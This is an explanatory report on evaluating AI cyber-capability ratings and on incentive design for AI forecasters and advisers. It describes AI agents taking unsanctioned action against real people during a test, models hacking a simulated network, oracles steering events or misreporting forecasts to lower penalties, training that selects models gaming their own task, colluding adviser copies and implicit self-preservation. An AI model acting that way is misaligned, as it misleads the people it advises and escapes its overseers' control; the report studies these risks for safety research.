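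If no serious attack follows, it is still unclear whether the rating was right. The safeguards may have stopped attackers, the model may never have been dangerous, or nobody may have tried to misuse it. The incentive to over-warn applies here too, because a rating is only exposed as wrong if an attack shows it was too low. But a company's safeguards can drive away its paying customers, which gives it a reason not to exaggerate.

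Evaluators can avoid relying on the later record by testing a model with its safeguards off, in a simulation where an attack harms nobody. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with three OpenAI models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how they performed on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike in earlier tests, AISI did not deliberately leave a way in for the models to find, and security experts reviewed the design.

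Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, at a median cost of about $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and a technical fault unrelated to the model cut short the twelfth. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The test could therefore have counted against OpenAI's Critical rating, whereas a year without incidents after release could not. AISI concluded that its results support the rating, in particular the condition about new attacks on well-protected targets.

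Such tests carry their own risks. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute disables some safety filters to find out what models can do, including whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. It also discloses that AI agents took unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations during one routine test. The models tested on Zero Energy had no internet access.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with any true success rate above about 74% on this network. More runs would narrow that range but would not show how the model would do on other networks. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether the models would escape detection or keep their access once defenders responded. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in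 but also less to search.

A configuration error made the test easier than AISI intended. The models started without login details but with more access to internal systems than planned, much as if an attacker had already gained a foothold. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than this test required.

The test also doesn't measure the effect of the safeguards. Evaluators would have to repeat the attacks with the safeguards on and let skilled testers try to get round them. Even then, they would not know how many criminals will try to use the model, or how well defended those criminals' targets will be. AISI plans to separate two of the remaining unknowns in the next version of Zero Energy by starting some runs outside the network and others from a foothold inside it.

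## Will an AI rewarded for accuracy steer events towards its predictions?

Approval ratings reward an adviser for pleasing people, so developers might prefer to reward it for accurate forecasts. AI safety researchers have long discussed a system like this, called an *oracle*, that only answers questions. A reward for accuracy works well if nobody acts on the answers, but if people do, an oracle can also score well by giving answers that make events easier to predict. Whether it would do so depends on how developers train it, and researchers disagree about what current methods produce.

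### Proper scoring rules

A *scoring rule* assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. Under squared error, that number is a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% receives a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if any other report has a worse expected score. Suppose a forecaster believes that a bank has a 40% chance of failing.

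| Announced chance | Penalty if the bank fails | Penalty if it survives | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

If q is the true chance of an event and p is the forecast, the expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², as in the earlier hospital example. The first term measures how unpredictable the event is. A forecaster who can't influence the event controls only the second term, which is zero when p equals q.

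Some penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the plain gap instead of its square, a forecaster who believed 40% would expect to lose 0.4 + 0.2p by announcing a probability p, and would do best by announcing 0%. The logarithmic score is strictly proper. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and developers use it in the initial training of large language models to score predictions of the next piece of text.

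### A bank with two self-consistent forecasts

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether the bank will fail this month. With no forecast, the chance is 30%. Any forecast below 70% makes some depositors nervous and raises the chance to 40%. A forecast of 70% or more starts a run on the bank and raises the chance to 98%. Two forecasts, 40% and 98%, are therefore *self-consistent*, or stable in the earlier sense, because each matches the chance of failure that results from publishing it.

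The second term of the penalty is zero for both forecasts. The first term is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the 40% forecast and 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02, for the 98% forecast. A system that picks the forecast with the lowest expected penalty will predict that the bank is almost certain to fail. Among 100 such banks, 98 would fail instead of 40, and anyone who checked the forecasts would find them perfectly calibrated.

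A different strictly proper rule would not remove the preference for extremes. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that under any strictly proper rule, a self-consistent forecast that lies between two other such forecasts never has the best score, so for a yes-or-no event the best-scoring one is always the highest or the lowest.

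The choice of scoring rule does affect which forecast scores better. Suppose developers subtract 0.5 from the penalty whenever the bank survives. The rule is still proper in the ordinary sense, because a forecaster without influence can't earn the bonus by changing the forecast. For the newspaper's AI, however, the expected penalty is now −0.06 for announcing 40% and about +0.01 for announcing 98%, so the lower forecast scores better. Because the AI's forecast affects whether the bank survives, the developers have in effect rewarded it for keeping the bank open.

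### When the best-scoring forecast is wrong

The forecast of 98% is self-consistent, meaning that it is true once the newspaper has published it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the best-scoring forecast usually is not self-consistent. For any strictly proper scoring rule, they construct cases in which people react weakly to the forecast and only one forecast is self-consistent, but another scores better. They also prove that if the reaction varies smoothly with the forecast and is drawn at random from a broad enough range, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0% or 100%.

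The reason is the same as in the hospital example, where a forecast that was slightly too high made the event easier to predict. Suppose 40% is self-consistent and each one-point change in the forecast moves the true chance by half a point in the same direction. A forecast of 39% is then half a point too low, which adds 0.000025 to the expected penalty. But it also makes the event easier to predict, which lowers the expected penalty by about 0.001, or 40 times as much. The gain disappears if small changes in the forecast have no effect, as in the bank example, where depositors react only when the forecast crosses 70%.

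Oesterheld and colleagues give their own example of a bank run, in which depositors' reactions vary smoothly with the forecast and the self-consistent forecasts of failure are 10%, 60% and 90%. With their formula for the reaction, a forecast of 100% gets the best score under squared error. The bank then fails about 95% of the time, so the forecast is alarming and also about five points too high.

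They also limit how large such errors can be. The *slope* is the most that the true chance can move for each point the forecast moves. Under squared error, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most the slope times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the earlier hospital example, the slope was 0.6 and the best-scoring forecast was 40.9%, which is 9.1 points from 50%, so the limit is about 5.5 points, which was the actual error. Because no forecast is more than 50 points from 50%, a slope of 0.2 allows errors of up to 10 points. Under the logarithmic score, the largest possible error is less than half as big.

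Errors were also common in simulations with more than two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 948 random reactions to forecasts about five possible outcomes. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. Because the reactions were invented, they don't show how much real audiences react.

For yes-or-no events, developers can design a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like, provided they know a limit on the slope. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule that achieves small errors must reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others, which they compare to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. Such a rule still favours one self-consistent forecast over another. With three or more outcomes, no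 proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

### Training that does not reward influence

These results describe a system that compares forecasts by the scores they would lead to, but developers can train a forecaster without making that comparison. In ordinary *gradient descent*, training takes each outcome as given and moves the forecast towards it. If the newspaper's AI announces 50%, such banks fail 40% of the time, so on average training lowers the forecast until it reaches 40%. If it starts at 80%, banks fail 98% of the time and training raises the forecast to 98%. The starting side of the 70% line determines where the forecast ends up. This kind of training never compares 40% with 98%, so it removes the reward for causing a bank run, but it can still produce one.

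Reinforcement learning brings back the incentive to steer events because it works by trial and error. The system tries various forecasts, receives a score for each and comes to favour those that score best. If it ever tries 98%, it will receive an average penalty of about 0.02 instead of 0.24, and training will push it towards that forecast.

Oesterheld and colleagues sort several other training methods in the same way. Some learning methods compare a forecaster's announcements with the best forecasts for the outcomes those announcements produced. Like the repeated retraining described earlier, these methods can lead to self-consistent forecasts. A prediction market in which each trader has little influence ends up close to a self-consistent price. Methods that estimate the score of each possible announcement, or that search for the learning procedure with the best total score, instead favour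 forecasts that make events predictable.

Developers can reintroduce the incentive without noticing. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a simple test in which a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The intended answer is zero for both, but if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first stops varying in the next round. The model can thus accept a larger error now to make the next round easier.

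Models trained by ordinary gradient descent gave the intended answer. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, in which several models learn side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. Many models now exploited the trick, although the performance measure had not changed. Models that had made their own task easier had lower errors, so the selection step kept them. In a simulated news service, the same addition made users' interests change more and faster. A company that tries several forecasters on live cases and keeps the most accurate one is selecting in a similar way by hand.

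As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried moving each model between separate copies of its environment, so that it would not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

### What kind of predictor does current training produce?

A system that has learned patterns in past data does not necessarily plan for its own influence on events. A model trained only on old records could not have been rewarded for influencing the outcomes, because they came before its forecasts. It could still learn from those records how people react to forecasts, and developers cannot easily tell how it would use that knowledge in a new situation.

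In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue that a large language model, after its initial training on text, is plausibly a predictive model of the world. They have in mind a *myopic* predictor, which makes each prediction as accurate as possible and does not distort early predictions to make later ones easier. They think training is more likely to produce such a model than one with most other aims, because prediction is a simple objective. They also list other possibilities, including an agent that seeks long-run accuracy and a deceptive agent that seeks power. They are unsure whether their description fits models further trained on human feedback.

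Bengio, Richardson and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They believe that current training leads to *implicit agency*, goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. They argue that a model that learns to imitate human writing plausibly picks up human drives such as self-preservation, and that training on human feedback makes the problem worse because it rewards answers for their effect on the people who judge them.

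The disagreement is therefore mainly about the initial training, since both groups see human feedback as a complication. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues suggest that the training objective alone does not determine whether a system is myopic, because the same objective produced both kinds of behaviour. Myopia seems the more natural assumption for a forecaster trained only by gradient descent on stored records. Developers have less reason to assume it of today's assistants, which also go through reinforcement learning.

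### Counterfactual oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from the pessimistic assumption that an oracle is an extremely capable agent and will do whatever earns the most reward. Their *counterfactual oracle* is meant to be safe even then, because it earns nothing when people read its answers. For the bank, it would work as follows:

1. The newspaper asks for the chance that the bank will fail this month.
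2. The oracle gives its answer to a sealed system, and a random draw decides whether to hide it. Suppose the chance of hiding it is 1%.
3. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits until the end of the month and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
4. If the draw does not hide the answer, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero. Only then does the newspaper read and publish the forecast.

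The oracle can earn a reward only for an answer that nobody reads, and an unread answer can't start a bank run. It therefore does best by predicting what will happen if its answer stays hidden. With no forecast, the bank has a 30% chance of failing, so answering 30% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.67 for answering 98%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company made a fixed profit. If people saw it, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. For a company that would have made 6 with the prediction hidden, the network learned to predict 6, but publishing that figure raised the profit to 7.8. A published prediction of 10.5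 would have been accurate.

Heitzig (2026) bases an objection on this mismatch in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. The answer assumes that nobody would read it, which its readers know is false. If the outcome depends on what they believe, the answer describes a situation they are not in. A depositor who reads "30%" faces a 40% chance that the bank will fail.

The objection is weaker when the forecast is a warning. On the ward where staff treat patients at risk of low blood pressure, a counterfactual oracle would predict 40%, the risk without action, however well the treatment works. A doctor deciding whether to act needs both that number and the risk with treatment. The risk with treatment can't be observed in cases where the forecast goes unread if nobody gives the treatment in those cases. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about asking whether a medical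 treatment will work. The answer is informative only if someone would still test the treatment when the draw hides the answer.

The design has practical limits too:

- **Scores are rare.** If the draw hides 1% of answers, 10,000 questions produce only 100 scores to learn from. Hiding more answers would speed up learning but leave more people without a warning.
- **The scoring must be automatic.** Someone has to define the question precisely in advance, and the oracle must have no way to manipulate the system that checks the outcome.
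- **Nobody may ask again.** If the newspaper responds to a hidden answer by putting the same question to a second oracle, the first may anticipate this. It would then predict a world in which people read the second oracle's forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which must choose from a short list of answers that are each thought to be safe. It is scored even when people read its answer. The short list might stop a clever system from persuading people to release it, but an oracle that can only say whether a bank will "fail" or "survive" can still start a bank run. They therefore advise against using it for questions where naming an unlikely outcome can make it likely.

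### LawZero's disinterested predictor

Armstrong and O'Rourke try to contain an agent that already has goals, while LawZero wants to train a predictor that never acquires any. LawZero is a nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced its plan, called Scientist AI. The system is meant to consider many competing theories and give more weight to those that are simple and agree with the data. Its forecasts would then be weighted averages over the theories, a result statisticians call a Bayesian posterior.

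The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues adds a formal safety argument that relies on two features of the training. First, the data distinguish claims from facts. A sentence in a newspaper enters the data as "this newspaper wrote that the bank is sound", and the system must separately estimate whether the bank is sound. This is meant to make the model explain what people say instead of imitating them. Second, training never rewards or selects a model for what happens after people use its answers. For example, developers may not release several versions and keep the one whose forecasts come true most often. They may add later outcomes to the data for a new model, but only as ordinary records.

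Bengio and colleagues call the result a *disinterested* predictor. It can still predict the effects of its own forecasts. For the bank, it would estimate the chance of failure after each possible announcement, and would find that 40% and 98% are both self-consistent. Separate software, not the predictor, then chooses between them using criteria that people have written and can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. If no forecast is self-consistent, the software can release the one that comes closest.

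A guardrail can also withhold a forecast if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far above the odds if the system stays silent. If the system stays silent, the bank has a 30% chance of failure, or odds of 0.43 to 1. Releasing the 40% forecast raises the odds to 0.67 to 1, an increase of about half. Releasing the 98% forecast raises them to 49 to 1, an increase of more than a hundredfold. A guardrail that blocked any forecast that at least tripled the odds would allow the 40% forecast and block the 98% one.

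This protection fails if the predictor underestimates harm. The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too far even behind the guardrail:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group untrained, randomly initialised predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is modest because nothing in the training rewards such errors.

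Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that seriously harming 100 users would require 100 wrong safety judgements per user, and that 1% of predictors make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 would be 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. In practice, a single model's errors are likely to be related. A model that misunderstood one sign of distress could misjudge thousands of conversations for the same reason, so the real share could be vastly larger.

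The proof is short, and nearly all the difficulty is in showing that C and R are small. Nobody can compute either directly. Testers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors that fit the objective equally well, but failing to find any would not prove it. Bengio and colleagues also have not finished developing a method for separating claims from facts in the data, and their guarantees of accuracy assume ever more data and computing power.

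LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary for the public, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case covers hidden goals in the predictor itself, but not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that developers build on top of the predictor. The theorem is also designed for harms that need many errors or very large ones, so it would offer little protection if one modest misjudgement could start a bank run.

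### Answers that contain more than one number

Heitzig wants an oracle that doesn't have to choose among self-consistent forecasts. He imagines a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, when forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if she heard it. An oracle that picks one of them sets her chance of success, though her question doesn't determine which one to pick. Heitzig's oracle instead uses a fixed rule to report a set of probabilities.

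People who receive a set of probabilities may act on any part of it. The rule therefore requires the set to contain exactly the probabilities that could result. Several sets may qualify, and the oracle reports the smallest. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, a result about ordered collections, guarantees that a smallest one exists. Unlike the fixed-point argument of 1954, it doesn't require people's reactions to be free of jumps.

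For the bank, the construction starts with the 30% chance of failure when there is no forecast. If people believed 30%, the chance would become 40%, so the set must include 40%. If they believed 40%, the chance would stay at 40%, so the set is complete. If the oracle must report an unbroken range, it reports "30% to 40%". This assumes that people react to a range no more strongly than they would to some single number within it. In general, under this and some other mild conditions, the range runs from the chance without a forecast to the self-consistent forecast that someone would reach by asking repeatedly.

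The answer can omit some self-consistent forecasts. If the start-up has a 40% chance of success without a forecast, the range is 10% to 40%, and the founder never learns that a forecast of 90% would also have been self-consistent. Heitzig offers a second version that includes every self-consistent forecast, but here it gives 10% to 90%, a range too wide to be of much use to her. He leaves open which version is better.

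The designs differ more clearly with a second bank, which has a 75% chance of failing if no forecast is published. Its depositors react to forecasts the same way as the first bank's, so a forecast below 70% would calm them. The table is for systems that can predict these reactions perfectly.

| Design | First bank: forecast | First bank: chance of failure afterwards | Second bank: forecast | Second bank: chance of failure afterwards |
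|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best expected score | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Counterfactual oracle | 30% | 40% | 75% | 98% |
| Scientist AI, releasing the safer self-consistent forecast | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Heitzig's smallest range | 30–40% | 40% | 75–98% | 98% |

The counterfactual oracle and Heitzig's oracle have no incentive to cause a run on the second bank, but their answers cause one anyway. Only the Scientist AI saves the bank, by steering depositors towards the better outcome. People wrote the rule for this steering, so it can be inspected. But someone still had to decide that the bank's survival was the better outcome, and depositors in a badly run bank might disagree. Heitzig suggests using his own rule for this step in LawZero's design. That would avoid the judgement, but the second bank would fail.

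Outside such an example, nobody knows the reactions in advance, so a system that compares announcements has to estimate what would follow each one, including those it never makes. Heitzig lists this as an open question because we can observe an outcome only for the answer the oracle gives.

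## How can an adviser be scored when only the chosen option's outcome is seen?

An adviser can limit a forecast's influence on whether it comes true by making a separate forecast for each option the user might choose, much as Zezulka and Genin proposed for treatment decisions. But the user chooses only one option, so nobody can check the forecasts for the others.

Suppose a doctor asks an AI adviser how likely each of two treatments is to cure a patient. Treatment A cures half of such patients and treatment B cures one in ten. The doctor gives the treatment with the higher forecast, and the adviser's penalty is the squared error of that forecast.

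| Adviser's forecasts | Treatment given | Cures per 100 patients | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 10% (honest) | A | 50 | 0.25 |
| A 0%, B 10% | B | 10 | 0.09 |

Forecasting a 0% recovery rate for A cuts the adviser's penalty by almost two thirds, but 40 fewer patients in every 100 are cured. The hospital would find nothing wrong in its records. About 10% of the patients on B recover, as forecast, and no outcome contradicts the forecast for A because nobody receives it.

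The adviser scores better by lying because B's results are easier to predict. If A cured 95% of patients, its results would be more predictable than B's, and the adviser would score best by being honest. The risk of such a lie is greatest when the best option has an uncertain outcome.

Experts who compete to improve a forecast can have another reason to steer the decision. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which experts take turns revising a public forecast for each option. The organiser pays them for improving the forecast of the option it chooses and cancels all bets on the rest. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market forecast is a 60% chance that Ann would finish a project on time and an 80% chance that Ben would. An expert agrees about Ben but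 thinks Ann's chance is 70%. If the expert corrects only Ann's figure, the manager hires Ben and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also pushes Ben's figure below 70%, the manager hires Ann, the weaker candidate, and pays the expert for correcting her figure.

### Why every option needs some chance

In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied users who always take the option that looks best. They proved that no scoring rule can then ensure that an adviser does best only by being honest about every option. A *symmetric* rule, which treats all outcomes alike, cannot even ensure that the adviser leads the user to the best option and is honest about that one. Squared error is symmetric because swapping the labels "cured" and "not cured" leaves the penalty unchanged.

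Chen, Kash and colleagues extended the result to users who sometimes choose at random. In a decision market, honesty is strictly the best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the final forecasts are. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives a short proof. Suppose the doctor would never give B after a certain final forecast, and two experts agree about A but disagree about B. Only results from A can affect their pay, and they expect the same results from A, so any report has the same expected pay for both. The best report for one expert is therefore also the best for the other, but it can't match both experts' beliefs.

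This is the same condition as positivity. With a single adviser, the theorem has exceptions, but they are rare. If a forecast leads the user to rule out an option, some almost identical forecast must leave every option some chance of being chosen.

### Dividing the score by the chance of the choice

Random choice alone does not remove the adviser's incentive to mislead. If the doctor gives the better-looking treatment to a random 95% of patients and the other treatment to 5%, an adviser scored by plain squared error still lowers its penalty by calling A hopeless. Dividing each penalty by the probability with which the doctor chose that treatment removes this incentive.

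| How the doctor chooses and scores | Expected penalty if honest | Expected penalty if A is called hopeless |
|---|---|---|
| Always the better-looking treatment | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 95% and 5%, plain squared error | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 95% and 5%, divided by the probability | 0.34 | 0.59 |

When the adviser is honest, the doctor gives A with probability 0.95 and divides its error by 0.95, and gives B with probability 0.05 and divides its error by 0.05. The probabilities cancel:

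expected penalty = 0.95 × (0.25 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.09 / 0.05) = 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34

The adviser can still change which treatment most patients receive, but this no longer affects its expected penalty. That penalty is the sum of the errors for both treatments, as if the doctor could check both forecasts every time. Calling A hopeless raises A's error from 0.25 to 0.50, with no offsetting reduction elsewhere. A rule like this, which depends on the forecast, the outcome, the option chosen and the probability of choosing it, is a *decision scoring rule*.

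Chen, Kash and colleagues compare the user to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions that are less likely to be marked unless the assistant gives those questions correspondingly more weight. The user doesn't have to fix the probabilities in advance, as long as the experts know that every option has some chance of being chosen and that the scoring will allow for that chance.

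Keeping the adviser honest this way lowers cures from 50 to 48 per 100 patients, because 5% of patients receive the treatment that the doctor knows is worse. The scores also vary widely. One patient in 200 receives B and is cured, and the honest adviser's penalty is then 0.81 / 0.05 = 16.2, almost 50 times the average. The doctor would need about 22 times as many patients to measure the adviser's average penalty as precisely as if both outcomes were visible for every patient.

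Giving the worse treatment, B, less often improves the choices but makes the scores even noisier. If only one patient in 1,000 received B, there would be 49.96 cures per 100 patients, but the honest adviser would lose 810 points whenever B cured a patient. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that the most an organiser might have to pay grows without limit as the probability of choosing the least likely option approaches zero.

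The user's commitment to test the adviser's forecasts may also not be credible. If an adviser forecasts that a treatment will kill a third of patients, no responsible doctor will give it to 5% of patients to test the forecast. An adviser that expects this refusal can call a good but unpredictable treatment deadly without being found out.

### Rewarding good results

Chen, Kash and colleagues describe an alternative that avoids random choice by giving a single adviser a stake in the result. For example, the doctor could award one point for every cure and subtract the forecast's squared error. If a treatment cures a share q of patients and the forecast is honest, the expected reward is q − q(1 − q) = q². That is 0.25 for A and 0.01 for B, so the adviser expects a higher reward if the doctor chooses A, and it has an incentive to forecast A's success accurately. It has no incentive to forecast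 B's success accurately, as long as its forecast for B stays below the one for A.

This escapes the impossibility result because the rule is not symmetric. It treats a cure as better than a failure, so the user has to say in advance how good each outcome is. That is easy with two outcomes, but Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, objects that it is often hard with more, and that the method can fail if an outcome changes what the user wants or the user's ability to report honestly. An adviser with a stake in reported cures would also gain if doctors recorded more cures than occurred.

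### Scoring advisers against each other

In Hudson's own solution, two or more advisers forecast the outcome of every option. For each option, the user believes the most favourable forecast, and then takes the option that looks best. Each adviser's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. The method uses neither random choice nor a reward for good results.

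In this table, adviser 1's lead is adviser 2's penalty minus its own.

| Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 | Treatment given | Penalties | Adviser 1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 10% | A 50%, B 10% | A | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 |
| A 0%, B 10% | A 0%, B 10% | B | 0.09 and 0.09 | 0 |
| A 0%, B 10% | A 50%, B 10% | A | 0.50 and 0.25 | −0.25 |
| A 50%, B 90% | A 50%, B 10% | B | 0.73 and 0.09 | −0.64 |

An adviser who steers the doctor to the more predictable treatment gains no lead, because both advisers' penalties fall equally. If both call A hopeless, either can gain 0.25 by telling the truth instead, because the doctor believes the more favourable forecast and gives A. Exaggerating B's prospects also fails, because the doctor then gives B, which tests the false forecast.

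Hudson proves that in every *equilibrium* (where no adviser can gain by changing only its own forecasts), the user takes the best option and all the advisers are honest about it. The advisers have no incentive to lie about the other options, but they don't always have an incentive to tell the truth about them. Hudson also proves that a symmetric scoring rule can give this guarantee only if it is zero-sum, so developers are unlikely to create such an incentive by accident.

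A user who wants honest forecasts for some of the other options can choose at random among the acceptable ones. Hudson shows that, under some conditions on how the user randomises, this gives advisers a strict incentive to be honest about every option that might be chosen. This method never requires the user to risk choosing a terrible option, unlike the method of Chen, Kash and colleagues.

The options have to be specific. If "give drug A" leaves the dose open, a forecast for drug A might influence the dose and therefore the result. Specifying every detail creates many options, but Hudson proves that the user can search them efficiently by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, which would take about ten comparisons for 1,000 options.

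### What the advisers know and want

Hudson's proofs assume that all the advisers know the true probabilities. If one knows more than another, it can again gain by steering. Suppose adviser 2 wrongly believes that A cures 30% of patients and B cures 40%. If adviser 1 is honest, the doctor gives A, and adviser 1 leads by 0.04, the square of its rival's 20-point error on A. If adviser 1 calls A hopeless, the doctor gives B because of adviser 2's forecast, and adviser 1 leads by 0.09, the square of its rival's 30-point error on B. As in the hiring example, the better-informed adviser gains by steering the user to the option that others have misjudged most.

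Hudson considers this less of a concern when both forecasts come from the same model. But two copies of a model can share a mistake. If both estimate that A cures only 5% of patients, their honest forecasts will lead the doctor to give B, and nobody will discover that A is better. Zero-sum scoring removes an incentive to misreport on the untried treatment, but it doesn't provide data on how well that treatment works. Under the 95% and 5% scheme, some patients would still receive A, and half of them would recover.

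Advisers could also collude. Their combined score is always zero, so they can't raise it, but if both had some other reason to get the doctor to give B, they could both call A hopeless without losing points. Either would score higher by breaking the agreement, which gives some protection. That protection would be weaker between copies of one model, if each predicted that the other would reason the same way.

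Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, works out how large an outside interest honest advice can withstand, though he leaves collusion as an open problem. He is concerned with paid advice from language models, where the adviser's report may also influence whoever judges the result. A consultant's confident plan, for example, might persuade a reviewer that the project went well. Honesty is safe if

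γ > D + 2Lε

Here γ (gamma) is what the adviser expects to lose by lying when the judge is independent, and D is the adviser's own interest in the decision. L is the most that the judge's verdict can change the payment, and ε (epsilon) is the most that the report can shift the probability of any verdict. If γ is 0.25, L is 1 and D is zero, the adviser does best by being honest as long as ε is below 12.5 percentage points. Paying ten times as much multiplies γ and L by ten but leaves D unchanged, so higher pay can outweigh the adviser's interest in the decision but not its influence over the judge.

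The evidence that zero-sum scoring works in practice is thin. Hudson trained small models in an artificial setting with eight options and eight possible outcomes, and let the training reward them for steering a simulated user's choice. Models scored in the ordinary way became very accurate about the options the user took, but much less accurate across all the options, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the user's results kept improving. Zero-sum scoring also reduced steering in models that had already learned it.

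However, the simulated user chose partly at random, even in a variant that excluded the worse half of the options. The experiment therefore didn't test the theory's most striking claim, that advisers stay honest when the user always takes the best option. Hudson's main suggestions for further work are to study more realistic settings and advisers who have different information.

### Judging a decision-maker against a critic

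Sometimes the question is whether to replace the decision-maker. A bank may want to know whether a rival model would choose loans better than its current one, and voters may ask the same about the opposition and the government. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a decision-maker who repeatedly chooses an option while an adviser recommends one. One of the two knows everything the other knows and more. An observer sees the choices, the recommendations and the results of the chosen options, and has to work out who is better informed.

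If the adviser and the decision-maker each pick the option they believe is best, the recorded outcomes may not be enough to score the adviser. In one of Babichenko's examples, a safe option always pays 2 and a risky one pays either 1 or 3. In a third of cases, both sides favour the safe option. In another third, both favour the risky one, and it pays 3 four times out of five. In the remaining third, the adviser recommends the risky option but the decision-maker chooses the safe one, so the risky option's payoff is never seen.

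At least two situations would produce this record. In one, the adviser is better informed, and the risky option would have paid 3 in 80% of the disputed cases, for an average of 2.6, so following the adviser would have helped. In the other, the decision-maker is better informed, and the risky option would have paid 3 in only 40% of those cases, for an average of 1.8, so following the adviser would have done harm.

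The observer can do better if the adviser and the decision-maker care only about winning the comparison. With two options, the observer adds the result to the decision-maker's total when the choice matches the recommendation and subtracts it when they differ. The decision-maker tries to match the adviser, who tries to avoid a match. Babichenko proves that if they choose at the same time, the better-informed side can guarantee that it wins in the long run.

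This test rewards bad decisions. Suppose everyone knows that one option is worth 9 and the other 1. A match or mismatch on the better option moves the total by nine points, compared with one point on the other, so the decision-maker protects itself by choosing the better option only one time in ten. It then gets 1.8 on average instead of 9. Babichenko proves that with two options, no test that averages a fixed score for each case can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more of the achievable benefit than the half guaranteed by tossing a coin.

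No test of this kind works in general if one side sees the other's choice first, as an opposition usually does. A test does work when the decision is whether to accept a risky project or stay with a safe option, provided the adviser speaks first. If the decision-maker goes first and chooses the safe option, the adviser may know that the risk was worth taking but cannot prove it.

Babichenko also offers three solutions. When both sides choose at the same time, the observer can run the test only in cases 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and reward good results in the others. Only 100 of the first 10,000 cases are then tests, and the share keeps shrinking. The two sides can also take turns making the decisions. Or both can forecast the result of whichever option the decision-maker takes, and the one with the lower squared error over time wins. Forecasts are more informative than recommendations because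 the observer can check them even when the two sides disagree about what to do. These results are mathematical and assume that one side has all the information the other has, but two real lending models would probably each have information the other lacked.

### Choosing which outcomes to report

An adviser can also mislead with accurate forecasts by leaving out a distinction that matters. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a company deciding whether to replace its old software.

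| Outcome | Value to the company | Chance with old software | Chance with new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

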